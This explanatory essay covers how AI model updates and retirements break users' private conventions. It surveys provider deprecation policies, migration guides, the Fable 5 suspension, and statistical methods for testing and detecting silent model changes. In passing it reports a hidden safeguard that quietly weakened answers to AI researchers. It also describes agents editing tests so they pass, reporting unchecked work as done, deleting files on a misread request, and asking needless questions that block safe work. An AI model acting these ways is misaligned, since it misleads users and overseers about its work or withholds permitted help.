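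A provider that adopted this rule would treat every broken private convention as its own fault. This attitude is useful because it keeps the provider from dismissing complaints by saying users should have written better prompts. OpenAI took a similar approach when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Developers of AI assistants would find the rule hard to follow. Kernel developers can usually undo one small change and keep the rest of the release. They also get reports that name the program and the error, whereas a user whose assistant has started deleting files may not notice for months. Because users' conventions conflict, any single default will break some of them.

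### Compatibility modes and editions

Some software keeps the old behaviour alongside the new and chooses between them. Around 2000, browser makers wanted to follow web standards, but many existing pages relied on older browsers' mistakes. Internet Explorer 5 for Windows, for instance, counted a box's border and inner margin as part of its width. A box with a stated width of 200 pixels, and inner margins of 20 and borders of 5 on each side, was 200 pixels across in that browser but 250 under the standard.

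Browsers solved this with *quirks mode*. They apply the standard rules to pages that open with a line called the doctype, and the old rules to pages without it. Nobody had to edit old pages, because browsers could treat a missing doctype as a sign that a page was probably old.

The programming language Rust has a similar system of *editions*, which programmers opt into. The 2018 edition made "async" a reserved word, so programmers could no longer use it as a variable name. A project that declares the 2015 edition can still do so, even with the newest compiler, and can work with projects written in later editions.

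An instruction file could also usefully state which model it was written for, so that a new model could recognize that a line such as "do not ask, just act" was meant for a more cautious predecessor. But the label would not make the new model behave like the old one. A provider cannot preserve the old handling of "tidy the folder" the way Rust's developers can preserve the old treatment of "async", because it has no exact record of what the old model did.

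### Deprecation periods

When developers do remove something, they usually announce it well ahead. Python 3 came out in December 2008 and could not run many programs written for Python 2. The Python developers first planned to end support for Python 2 in 2015, then postponed the date to 2020 because so many people still depended on it. Users had more than eleven years to switch, and those who didn't could keep running Python 2, but without further security fixes.

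The biggest difference between ordinary software and a commercial AI model is the option to keep an old copy. Most users of ChatGPT or Claude have no copy because the model runs on the provider's computers, so they lose access to the old version when the notice period ends.

### Where the comparison fails

Ordinary programs have features that make these practices workable, and language models mostly lack them.

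A library's documentation lists its functions and what each one returns, so its developers can promise to keep that behaviour and remain free to change the rest. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out principles for its models, but no document could state what a model will do with every request. AI developers therefore can't divide a model's behaviour in this way.

Ordinary programs can receive an enormous number of inputs, but engineers can read the code, see which inputs it treats alike, and test a few from each group. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights in this way to find every phrase whose meaning an update has changed. Testing every input isn't practical either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible sequences of just 20 tokens.

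A conventional program normally gives the same result for the same input, so a single run can show that an update broke something. A model's answers vary, so a single run may not. Developers could once reduce the variation with the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated October 21, 2026 rejects that setting, and for newer models, earlier API versions already rejected any value but the default.

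A developer can restore one old function and keep the rest of an update. A model's behaviours all come from the same weights, so a user can't get its better programming without its new way of tidying folders. Providers offer some settings, such as effort levels and personality, but only for behaviour they have decided to make adjustable.

Even a limited update can affect many behaviours at once. On July 31, 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek replaced the preview of its V4 Flash model with an official release. According to its *Change Log*, DeepSeek kept the model's size and architecture and only redid the post-training. Developers could call the model exactly as before. In software terms the update resembled a patch, but DeepSeek advertised "significantly enhanced agent capabilities".

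### What providers promise

The providers have borrowed fixed versions and deprecation periods from software practice, and they apply them mainly to customers who use the API.

Almost every Anthropic model name now refers to a fixed version. In 2025 Anthropic still offered aliases, which its *Models overview* said typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of that snapshot's release. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, names without a date, such as claude-opus-4-6, also refer to a single snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls the belief that such names move to the latest version "a common misconception".

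Google still uses aliases that it moves to new models. On May 19, 2026, it pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to a copy of its changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026). A developer who used that alias got the new model without changing anything.

An alias doesn't necessarily outlast the version behind it. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether switching from a dated version of GPT-5 mini to the plain name "gpt-5-mini" would keep the service running. It would not, because OpenAI will shut down both names on December 11, 2026.

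| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a fixed version | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | claude-opus-4-6 | gemini-3.5-flash |
| Minimum notice in the API | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialized ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | Advance notice, with no fixed length |
| After retirement | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity | Requests fail with a "404 error" (not found) | Requests typically fail with a 404 error |

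The Google column combines Google Cloud's description of the error with Google's note on advance notice, which a Hacker News user quoted in a reply to mijoharas. In the note, Google also says the listed shutdown dates are the earliest possible.

Customers can't always count on the stated minimum notice. OpenAI allows itself to act faster for safety or compliance reasons. It also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. It promises six months for generally available models, and GPT-4.1 does not look like a specialized variant.

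A long notice period is less useful if there is nothing suitable to move to. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer with a live product asked what would replace Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to retire on June 17, 2026. The only newer models the developer had found were still previews. Google was still serving the 2.5 models in September, when it closed them to new users to save capacity but said existing users could keep them until further notice. This compromise is useful because it protects people who may have formed habits around the models and keeps others from forming them.

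When users reach a model through another company's product, that company can give them less notice than the model's provider does. GitHub (2026) announced on July 31 that its programming assistant, Copilot, would drop Claude Opus 4.6 on September 1. Anthropic will not retire the model before February 5, 2027, so Copilot users lost it at least five months before users of Anthropic's API. GitHub let individual subscribers on annual plans keep another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

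Chat app users get the least protection. OpenAI emails API customers using a model it plans to retire, and their software can look up the shutdown date automatically. On its general help page about model changes, OpenAI promises ChatGPT users no minimum notice. It tells them that it periodically retires older models, that the change can feel disruptive, and that crisis support is available if it affects them emotionally. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT eleven months before the model's planned API shutdown.

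This difference is partly reasonable, since a company that has built a product on a model may need months to test a replacement. But developers are also better equipped for a change, because they can pin a version, keep records of its replies, and compare two models on the same requests. A chat user with a private convention usually has only their memory of how the assistant used to behave.

### Errors and silent changes in a migration guide

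Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much software compatibility practice can offer. It lists the code changes developers need to make, depending on which model they are switching from. The table gives some examples, including the change in default effort described earlier.

| Change | Moving from | What happens if the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The old tool for operating a computer no longer works | Fable 5.1 | Error, except on Amazon Bedrock |
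| A less capable model can no longer act as "advisor", a second model that the main one consults | Fable 5.1 | Error |
| Developers can't turn private reasoning off | Opus 5 | Error |
| The default effort rises from medium to high | Opus 5.5 | The request succeeds |
| At high effort settings, the model may start subagents to review its work | Fable 5.1 | The request succeeds, possibly at a higher cost |
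| Comments the model writes between actions move to another part of the response | Opus 5 | The request succeeds, but the comments may disappear from the screen |

Anthropic says four changes can break code written for Fable 5.1. Three of them cause an error by default. With the fourth, described earlier, the request succeeds but reasoning is lost when a conversation moves back to Fable 5.1.

The last row of the table could affect safety. Suppose a user watches an agent's running comments and stops it when it writes that it is about to remove something. If the developer switches models without updating the display, the comments may disappear and the user loses a chance to step in, even though the agent's instructions and the user's words haven't changed.

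Error checks mostly cover the format of a request. A provider's software can compare each setting with a list of allowed values and reject any that are no longer valid. It has no such list for what a user means by "tidy", so if the new model interprets the word differently, the software still accepts the request.

When a provider can detect a change, it can choose whether the change causes an error. If a developer's software edits earlier messages and sends old reasoning back, Anthropic lets the developer choose between an error, which is the default, and dropping the affected reasoning. It recommends dropping the reasoning only as a stopgap. The default is sensible because developers must opt in if they want their software to continue despite the change.

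OpenAI's advice also concentrates on preserving settings. *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol*, a migration guide for coding agents, begins with the principle "Do not perform a blind model-string replacement." One danger is that the developer never specified a reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 commonly defaulted to no reasoning, but GPT-5.6 defaults to medium, so most programs that omit the setting become slower and more expensive after the upgrade. In programs that use an older interface together with certain tools, the omission makes the request incompatible.

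To avoid both problems, OpenAI recommends setting the old value explicitly and adjusting it only after the new model works. It also tells the agent to leave an old model in place if the reason for using it is unclear. This is good practice for anything that appears in the code, but an agent that followed every step could still break a user's private convention, which doesn't appear there.

### DeepSeek's changing names

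A fixed name guarantees a fixed model only if the provider has promised one. DeepSeek's names have often worked as aliases. DeepSeek records eleven changes to the model behind "deepseek-chat" between May 2024 and April 2026, including two a week apart in September 2025.

When DeepSeek merged its chat and programming models in September 2024, it kept both old names "for backward compatibility" and pointed them at the merged model. Programs that used either name continued to run, as a software engineer would want from a stable interface. For users with private conventions, this is riskier than an outright failure, because no error alerts them when the model's behaviour changes.

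DeepSeek planned a larger substitution in September 2026. When it launched V4.1 Flash, it announced that from September 14 it would send all requests for V4 Pro, its larger model, to V4.1 Flash until it released V4.1 Pro, for which it gave no date (DeepSeek, 2026).

The plan does not appear to have taken effect. DeepSeek later wrote that it would keep offering V4 Pro after September 14 "in response to user demand", with billing unchanged. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing services, reports that the reversal came before the deadline. The original announcement is still online, so anyone who read only that would think the switch went ahead.

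The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) describes two main objections from developers. The first was that someone who had tested a workflow on V4 Pro might not want to start testing V4.1 Flash in a live product. The second came from a developer of education software, who said that new models differ in how closely they follow safety instructions, so every change requires another review of the content shown to students.

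There were also arguments for the switch. V4.1 Flash cost about a third as much as V4 Pro for output, and DeepSeek cited tests in which it beat V4 Pro on performance and speed. The article also calls automatic rerouting gentler than an error that breaks a product. But developers had only four days after the announcement to find out whether the new model suited their own tasks.

DeepSeek did go ahead with a smaller substitution on September 10, when it retired V4 Flash and temporarily sent requests for it to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. Someone who had requested "deepseek-v4-flash" since April would by then have used three models: the preview, the July release and V4.1 Flash. The users who saved V4 Pro did not keep the model they had started with in April either, because DeepSeek had replaced the preview under the same name on August 13.

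DeepSeek has also used a name that included its own expiry date. In December 2025 it offered a temporary model, V3.2-Speciale, at a web address containing "expires_on_20251215", so developers who copied the address into a program also had the retirement date in their code.

### Claude Fable 5's first weeks

Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model name, but says the surrounding systems can change. These include the router, the safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that block risky requests) and the software that selects each word. Anthropic expects the resulting differences to be minor. In the notation used earlier, pinning holds v fixed but not all of c.

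That distinction mattered soon after Claude Fable 5 was released on June 9, 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had given the model a safeguard that would recognize requests about developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. A researcher could have received a deliberately weaker answer and taken it for the model's best. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert called this hidden loss of access "appalling". Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible.

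On June 12, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for everyone. The US government had ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the models, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and disagreed that this justified a recall.

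The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day under the same name. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice.

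When a programmer's harmless request triggers the classifier, another model does the work, so the difference is not minor. The notice makes this much safer than a silent change, because the programmer knows which replies to check. The suspension probably broke few private conventions, because people had used Fable 5 for only three days. If they had used it for a year, Anthropic still could not have protected them with a notice period, because it had to comply at once.

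### Keeping old versions or forcing change

Software practice offers no simple answer to how long a provider should keep an old model. Even the Linux developers, who have a rule against breaking users' programs, make rare exceptions when they can't close a security hole any other way.

An old model's faults can affect people other than the users who prefer it. In the OpenAI tests described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved much more often than GPT-6 Astra. A company that pins Sol to protect its staff's habits also keeps the higher rate of misbehavior, which may harm its customers. Anthropic gives "safer and more capable models" as one reason for retiring old ones.

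In ordinary software, a developer can often repair a fault and leave the rest alone. In May 2017, for example, Microsoft responded to a worldwide attack by issuing a security fix for Windows XP, three years after ending support for it. An AI provider can't change a model's weights and still offer the same snapshot, but it can add a classifier around them. Fable 5's new classifier closed the reported gap but also blocked harmless work.

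Keeping an old model available also takes computers to run it and staff to maintain it, even if few people use it. Anthropic retires models mainly to make room for new ones. It lists 16 active models and retired eight during 2026.

Forced change does harm that is harder for providers to see. Users have to relearn where the model makes mistakes, and some will lose a safeguard without noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces people who value it to switch, ends some researchers' comparisons, and creates safety risks. A provider can measure the cost of running an old model but has no comparable figure for the harm caused by broken conventions, so it will probably underestimate that harm.

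The best policy therefore depends on why the provider is replacing the model. If the model endangers other people, the provider should withdraw it immediately and explain why. If the provider has a better or cheaper model, it should offer both versions for a few months, as Google has done for existing users of Gemini 2.5. Chat users need that overlap as much as developers do.

When the overlap between the old and new models ends, the provider must choose between returning an error and sending requests to the new model. For an agent that can delete files or make payments, an error is usually safer, because someone has to look at the change before the agent acts again. But an error can also harm people, for example by stopping an agent that sends patients their appointment reminders overnight. For ordinary conversation, a clearly announced switch is more convenient, and a wrong answer is usually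 easier to correct than a deletion.

Some users can avoid the choice by running a model themselves. DeepSeek publishes the weights of V4.1 Flash, so a company with enough hardware can keep that version for as long as it likes, much as people kept their copies of Python 2. The model has 552 billion parameters, far too many for most people's computers. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". Until it does, preserving the weights doesn't help a user who wants an old version back.

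## How to test conventions and carry them to a new model

Few people can keep an old model version permanently, but many can use it alongside its replacement for a few weeks or months. During that time they can find out which of their private conventions the new version breaks. Software teams already test their products before changing models, and most of their methods also work for testing one person's conventions.

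### Listing the conventions

The user starts by looking through past conversations for repeated requests, rereading instruction files, and noting what they take for granted in the assistant's replies. For each convention, they write down what it should mean, how a new version could misread it, and what problems the mistake would cause.

| Phrase | Intended meaning | Plausible misreading | Cost of a misreading |
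|---|---|---|---|
| "Tidy the folder" | Archive old files, delete nothing | Deletes old files | Possibly permanent loss |
| "Can you deploy this?" | Check and answer, but don't deploy | Deploys the change | Customers get an unfinished change |
| "Only look at the tests" | Read the tests, change nothing | Edits a test so that it passes | A hidden fault |
| "Done", in a reply | The totals match the source data | The figures are in place but unchecked | Wrong figures reach a funder |
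| "Short version" | Three bullet points | One paragraph | A few seconds |

The last column shows which conventions are worth testing. "Short version" doesn't need a test, because the user will notice a mistake at once and can ask again.

*Test Before You Deploy* recommends that companies do something similar by writing measurable rules for how the model must behave, grouping their tests by risk, and holding back an update that fails in any group. In its example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests and commit no security violations. Its own trial ran 25 prompts three to five times each. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests a hidden change in Anthropic's systems, but with so few runs the failure could easily have been chance.

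### Running both versions safely

In a useful test case, the right and wrong readings lead to different actions. A folder for testing "tidy" should contain duplicates, old drafts and an old file the user would miss, since an empty folder wouldn't show how the assistant interprets the word. The tests should also include harmless requests that the assistant should carry out without asking, because otherwise a version that asks about everything would pass every test.

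The assistant should work on a fresh copy of the folder in each run, with no access to real email, payments or a live website. Both versions need the same instruction files, memory and settings. It also helps to alternate between the versions, so that a temporary fault at the provider affects both.

The user compares which files each version moved, changed or deleted, and whether it asked first. The wording of the reply is a poor guide because it varies more easily, and "the folder is tidy" can follow whichever action the model took. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by which of several equivalent tools it picks, such as which of three calendar tools it uses to schedule a meeting. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When the researchers added system prompts to unchanged models, it wrongly reported a different model 7% of the time, compared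 with 67% for an established test based on text.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple measure of how much an update changes behaviour:

D = probability that g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g(x) is the kind of outcome a version produces for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the matter to a person or authorizing an action. A difference between versions isn't necessarily a failure, but it shows which requests to inspect. The measure misses changes within one kind of outcome, so someone testing "tidy" should record "archived" and "deleted" as separate outcomes rather than as "acted".

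Runs of the same version sometimes differ. If a version asks before deleting in 95% of runs, two of its runs will differ 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), so a D near that level is not evidence of a change.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the old version asks before deleting in 19 of 20 runs and the new one in 12 of 20. Fisher's exact test shows how surprising this would be if the two versions behaved alike. Nine of the 40 runs had no question, and only one of those came from the old version. If the nine had fallen at random among the 40 runs, the chance of the old version having at most one would be

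[C(20,0) × C(20,9) + C(20,1) × C(20,8)] ÷ C(40,9) ≈ 0.0098

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this, giving p ≈ 0.02. The difference is probably real.

The size of the difference is much less certain. By a standard method, the Wilson interval, the new version's true rate of asking could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Twenty runs can also miss a difference this large. If the true rates were 95% and 60%, the test would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 72% of the time.

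The more familiar formula for an interval assumes a bell-shaped distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this formula is unreliable in small tests of language models, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals remain reliable. If a version never fails in 20 runs, for example, the familiar formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if failure were impossible.

A version with failure rate r passes all n runs with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for r gives the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out at 95% confidence after n runs without a failure: r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

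| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% chance of deleting files per run is too high for a weekly chore, because it means a 41% chance of at least one deletion within a year. Few people will run 299 tests of one phrase, let alone 2,995. For rare but destructive actions, a technical block is better than testing. The software around the assistant can refuse delete commands or move deleted files to a recoverable bin. This works however the model interprets "tidy", but it has to cover overwriting as well as deletion.

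Comparisons based on two or three runs are common and often wrong. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of a single combination than between the averages of the six. With three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Larger differences take fewer runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement in a benchmark score takes about nine runs per agent, and a one-point improvement 36. But each of those runs covers a whole benchmark, and a user testing one phrase gets far less data per run.

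In *AgentAssay* (2026), Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, calculates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. A complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's software can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail", which is sensible when the data don't support either verdict. It can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which cut the number of runs by 78% in his experiments. Early stopping needs a test designed for it, because a user who checks the p-value after every run and stops when it looks significant will get too many false alarms.

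Testing many phrases also produces false alarms. With 20 phrases and a threshold of 0.05, about one could appear to change by chance. Dividing the threshold by 20 makes this unlikely, but the result of 0.02 above would no longer pass. If misreading that phrase would cause serious problems, it is better to repeat its test with new runs than to ignore the result.

### Repairing a convention and testing again

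The usual fix is to write down what the old model understood without being told, for example, "When I say tidy, move old files to the archive and delete nothing." Writing out every expectation this way can make the model follow each one less reliably, so it makes sense to start with the phrases the new model misunderstood.

OpenAI advises developers to run the old prompt on the new model before editing the prompt, then make the smallest change that fixes a measured failure. Someone who switches the model, rewrites the instructions and changes the effort level all at once can't tell which change caused a problem.

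Repairs can also break what was working. Davari, Garg and colleagues took prompts that software had refined for GPT-3.5 and moved them to GPT-4o (*Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, 2025). On a set of questions about a table of penguins, the transferred prompt scored 95.8%. After the software had rewritten it 15 times in response to errors, it scored 92.3%, because the rewrites had deleted useful instructions. When the software also tried to preserve the instructions behind correct answers, the score rose to 98.0%. Both models are old, but anyone editing an instruction file should still rerun the cases that passed, as well as the ones that failed, after each repair.

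The user should also set aside a few test cases until the end. Suppose that with a repaired instruction, the assistant asks before deleting in 90% of runs. That instruction has a 12% chance of passing all 20 runs in a test. If the user tries five wordings that are all this good, there is a 48% chance that at least one passes all 20 by luck. New cases would probably show that it still fails sometimes.

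The results and full transcripts are worth saving, with the date and the exact name of each version. At the next update, the user will need today's new version as the basis for comparison, and the provider may have retired it before the user thinks to test it.

### How two companies changed models

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, Tursio, moved a search product from one OpenAI model to another. The product turns a plain-English question into a database query, using 33 model calls on average. Tursio had written its prompts for GPT-4-32k, which passed all the company's tests. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%.

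In several of the failures, GPT-4.1 silently interpreted words differently. It no longer took "over time" as a request to sort results by date, and it misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. It also inferred less unless the prompt told it to. Tursio rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

The company also built what it calls a migration testbed of 110 questions drawn from hundreds of customers' workloads. The easy questions name each operation directly, the moderate ones rephrase easy questions, and the hard ones leave operations implied, as in "List employees having more than 5 tasks over last two months." Staff run the testbed on the new model, use the provider's guide to rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. They then run the company's ordinary tests, and if any fail, they extend the testbed and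 start again.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and its own staff report that this procedure reduces the time to a couple of weeks. They had no comparison group, so some of the saving may come from practice, or from prompts that were already explicit by the second migration. The perfect score is also on tests that the staff had been working to pass. Still, the hard questions are a good model for testing private conventions because, by design, they omit what users leave out.

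Staff at Verint, a customer-service software company, describe a larger system in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026). The system uses a company's documents to answer questions and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement. It first excluded models that broke the required output format, then compared the rest on correct answers, replies of "I don't know", style and speed.

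Grading thousands of answers by hand would have taken too long, so Verint used another model as a judge and measured how often the judge was wrong. Three people graded a sample of answers together. On questions like those of Verint's customers, the best judge accepted 37 of 40 correct answers and 5 of 14 wrong ones. With a small allowance for the size of the sample, this gives a true-positive rate (TPR) of about 0.905 and a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 0.375. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the judge sees it, then

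chance that an accepted answer is correct = TPR ÷ (TPR + FPR) = 0.905 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 71%

An answer the judge rejects still has about a 13% chance of being correct. Verint repeated the calculation many times with slightly different error rates to get a range for the difference between two models that accounts for the judge's unreliability. Its main choice, Qwen3-32B, answered an estimated 9.8 percentage points more of these questions correctly than the old model, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2.

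Verint also tried to adapt its prompt to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, another of the chosen models. It tried manual edits, Amazon's automatic tool and an optimizer called MIPROv2, but none produced a clear overall improvement. Amazon's tool made answers to a public set of questions slightly worse. MIPROv2 raised correctness on Verint's own questions, but "I don't know" replies rose from 2.1% to as much as 7.5%, and the gain did not carry over to the public set.

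Tursio needed new prompts and Verint didn't, perhaps because Verint's prompt already told the model to use only the supplied documents and follow a set format. Tursio's old prompt left more for the model to infer. This is only a guess, since the two products do different work.

Casey and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets were small and only in English, that they used a single judge model, and that they checked style by searching for a few unwanted phrases. When applied to private conventions, their method could also approve a model that fails on one customer's most important phrase, because it compares average correctness. A program that compares the files before and after would be a better check for deletions than a judge that accepts a third of wrong answers.

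### Detecting a change nobody announced

All of this assumes the user knows an update is coming. Researchers have developed ways to detect a change from outside by sending the same prompts to an *endpoint* (the address where a provider serves a model) at different times and comparing the replies.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare samples of text character by character or token by token. With about ten samples per prompt, their test typically detected 77.4% of the alterations they made to open models, such as storing the weights less precisely. In the summer of 2024, they found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. They also detected a change in how a model continued Wikipedia articles after they trained it further on computer code, which shows that an update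 aimed at one skill can affect unrelated requests.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method. Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this several times in each of two periods. If ā_i and b̄_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of different tokens, the test statistic is

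S = (1 ÷ n) × Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

For example, suppose one token's average moves from −0.1 to −0.3 and another's from −2.4 to −1.6. Then S = (0.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.5. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two random groups and recalculate S. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the observed value.

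They tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models, including versions that had received only one step of extra training. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
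| Gao and colleagues' text comparison | 0.670 | $146 |

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the providers they contacted said they could not share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from a change of hardware. Also, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities.

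*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the weights can change which one is more likely. The method achieved an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The method works best at the lowest temperature setting, which Anthropic's newest API version rejects. Five prompts sampled ten times each worked better than one prompt sampled 50 times, which is a good reason to test a convention on several folders.

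Other detectors compare linguistic features of the text, as in *You've Changed* (2025), or accumulate evidence from a fixed set of ordinary prompts, as in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). A developer can use any of the detectors to decide when to rerun the tests of "tidy" and "deploy", but none shows which phrase has changed meaning. They are also of little use to people who chat in an app, because they usually can't see token probabilities or control the system prompt.

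### What ordinary users can do

Most users have no test suite, and some learn of an update only after the old version is gone. They can still try their two or three riskiest phrases on copies of some files. Five good results rule out very little (see the table of failure rates), so a backup protects users better than a short test.

There appears to be no published test of whether any of the following remedies preserves private conventions through an update.

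| Remedy | Nearest evidence | Status for private conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Written glossary | Models meet stated requirements more often than unstated ones | Proposed |
| Old and new versions side by side | Ten people used two face-search models for two weeks | In use for some models, effect unmeasured |
| Notices based on a user's own habits | OpenAI has replayed past conversations on new models | Proposed |
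| Questions about ambiguous requests | Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra ask more often | In use, effect unmeasured |

A glossary is a short instruction file that defines the user's phrases, such as "'grey day' means I am having a panic attack". It takes a little time to write and needs checking after each update, because the new model may interpret the definitions differently. Its greater weakness is that people can only define what they have noticed. Reviewing what the assistant did when they used a phrase before would help more than trying to remember what the phrase meant. A glossary of five phrases that would cause serious problems if misread is likely to work better than one of fifty.

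Side-by-side access to the old and new versions lets people try the same request on each, but this takes time, and the provider has to pay to run both. People also may not learn much from the comparison. Ten people who could switch between two face-search models formed preferences but disagreed about how the models differed. With an assistant that acts on files, running a request twice could also repeat any damage. It would be more useful to have a preview where each version lists what it would move or delete and the user approves one list.

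**Personal change notices.** Providers don't yet consistently publish even the basic facts about model changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine providers on how well they disclose these changes. Only two published a central list showing which fixed version each alias points to. The average score was 44% of the maximum, and no provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated for safety. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) adds that providers announce changes, if at all, in documents they can edit at any time.

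Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider should have to disclose a change or re-evaluate the system when its capabilities change, when its behaviour drifts, or when the provider alters certain components. This would be a clear improvement, but users still couldn't learn from a general notice how the update affects their own requests. To tell them, the provider would have to replay each user's recurring requests on both versions in a simulation and report where the actions differ. The notice might read, "You often ask me to tidy this folder. The new version may delete files when you do."

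This would take computing time for every user, and the provider would have to analyse private conversations, so people should be able to refuse. If the provider checked 40 habits per user at the 5% level, it could also send each user about two false warnings per update, and people would soon stop reading them. Limiting the warnings to deletions, payments and messages sent to other people would make them rarer and more useful.

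**Questions.** An assistant can ask what "tidy" means before acting, and a question is worthwhile when

chance of a misreading × cost of the misreading > cost of the question

Suppose a user takes 30 seconds to answer a clarifying question. If a wrong deletion would destroy five hours of work, the assistant should ask even when the chance of a misreading is only 1 in 600. If the mistake would be a badly formatted list that takes two minutes to fix, it should ask only when the chance is above 1 in 4.

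When an assistant asks too many questions, the important ones become less effective. If it would misread 5 of 1,000 requests and asks about 100 of them, the user answers at least 20 questions for each mistake prevented, and may start approving everything without reading. Questions also stop work when nobody is there to answer. OpenAI warns developers that repeating "ask first" in a prompt can block safe work on the user's own machine. Verint's experiment showed a related trade-off. The prompts that reduced wrong answers did so partly by making the model decline more often.

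A new version also won't ask for clarification when a request seems clear, even if it has misread "tidy" as "delete". Requiring confirmation before any permanent deletion avoids this problem, because the rule applies however the model interprets the request. The user would see few confirmation requests, since most requests don't delete anything.
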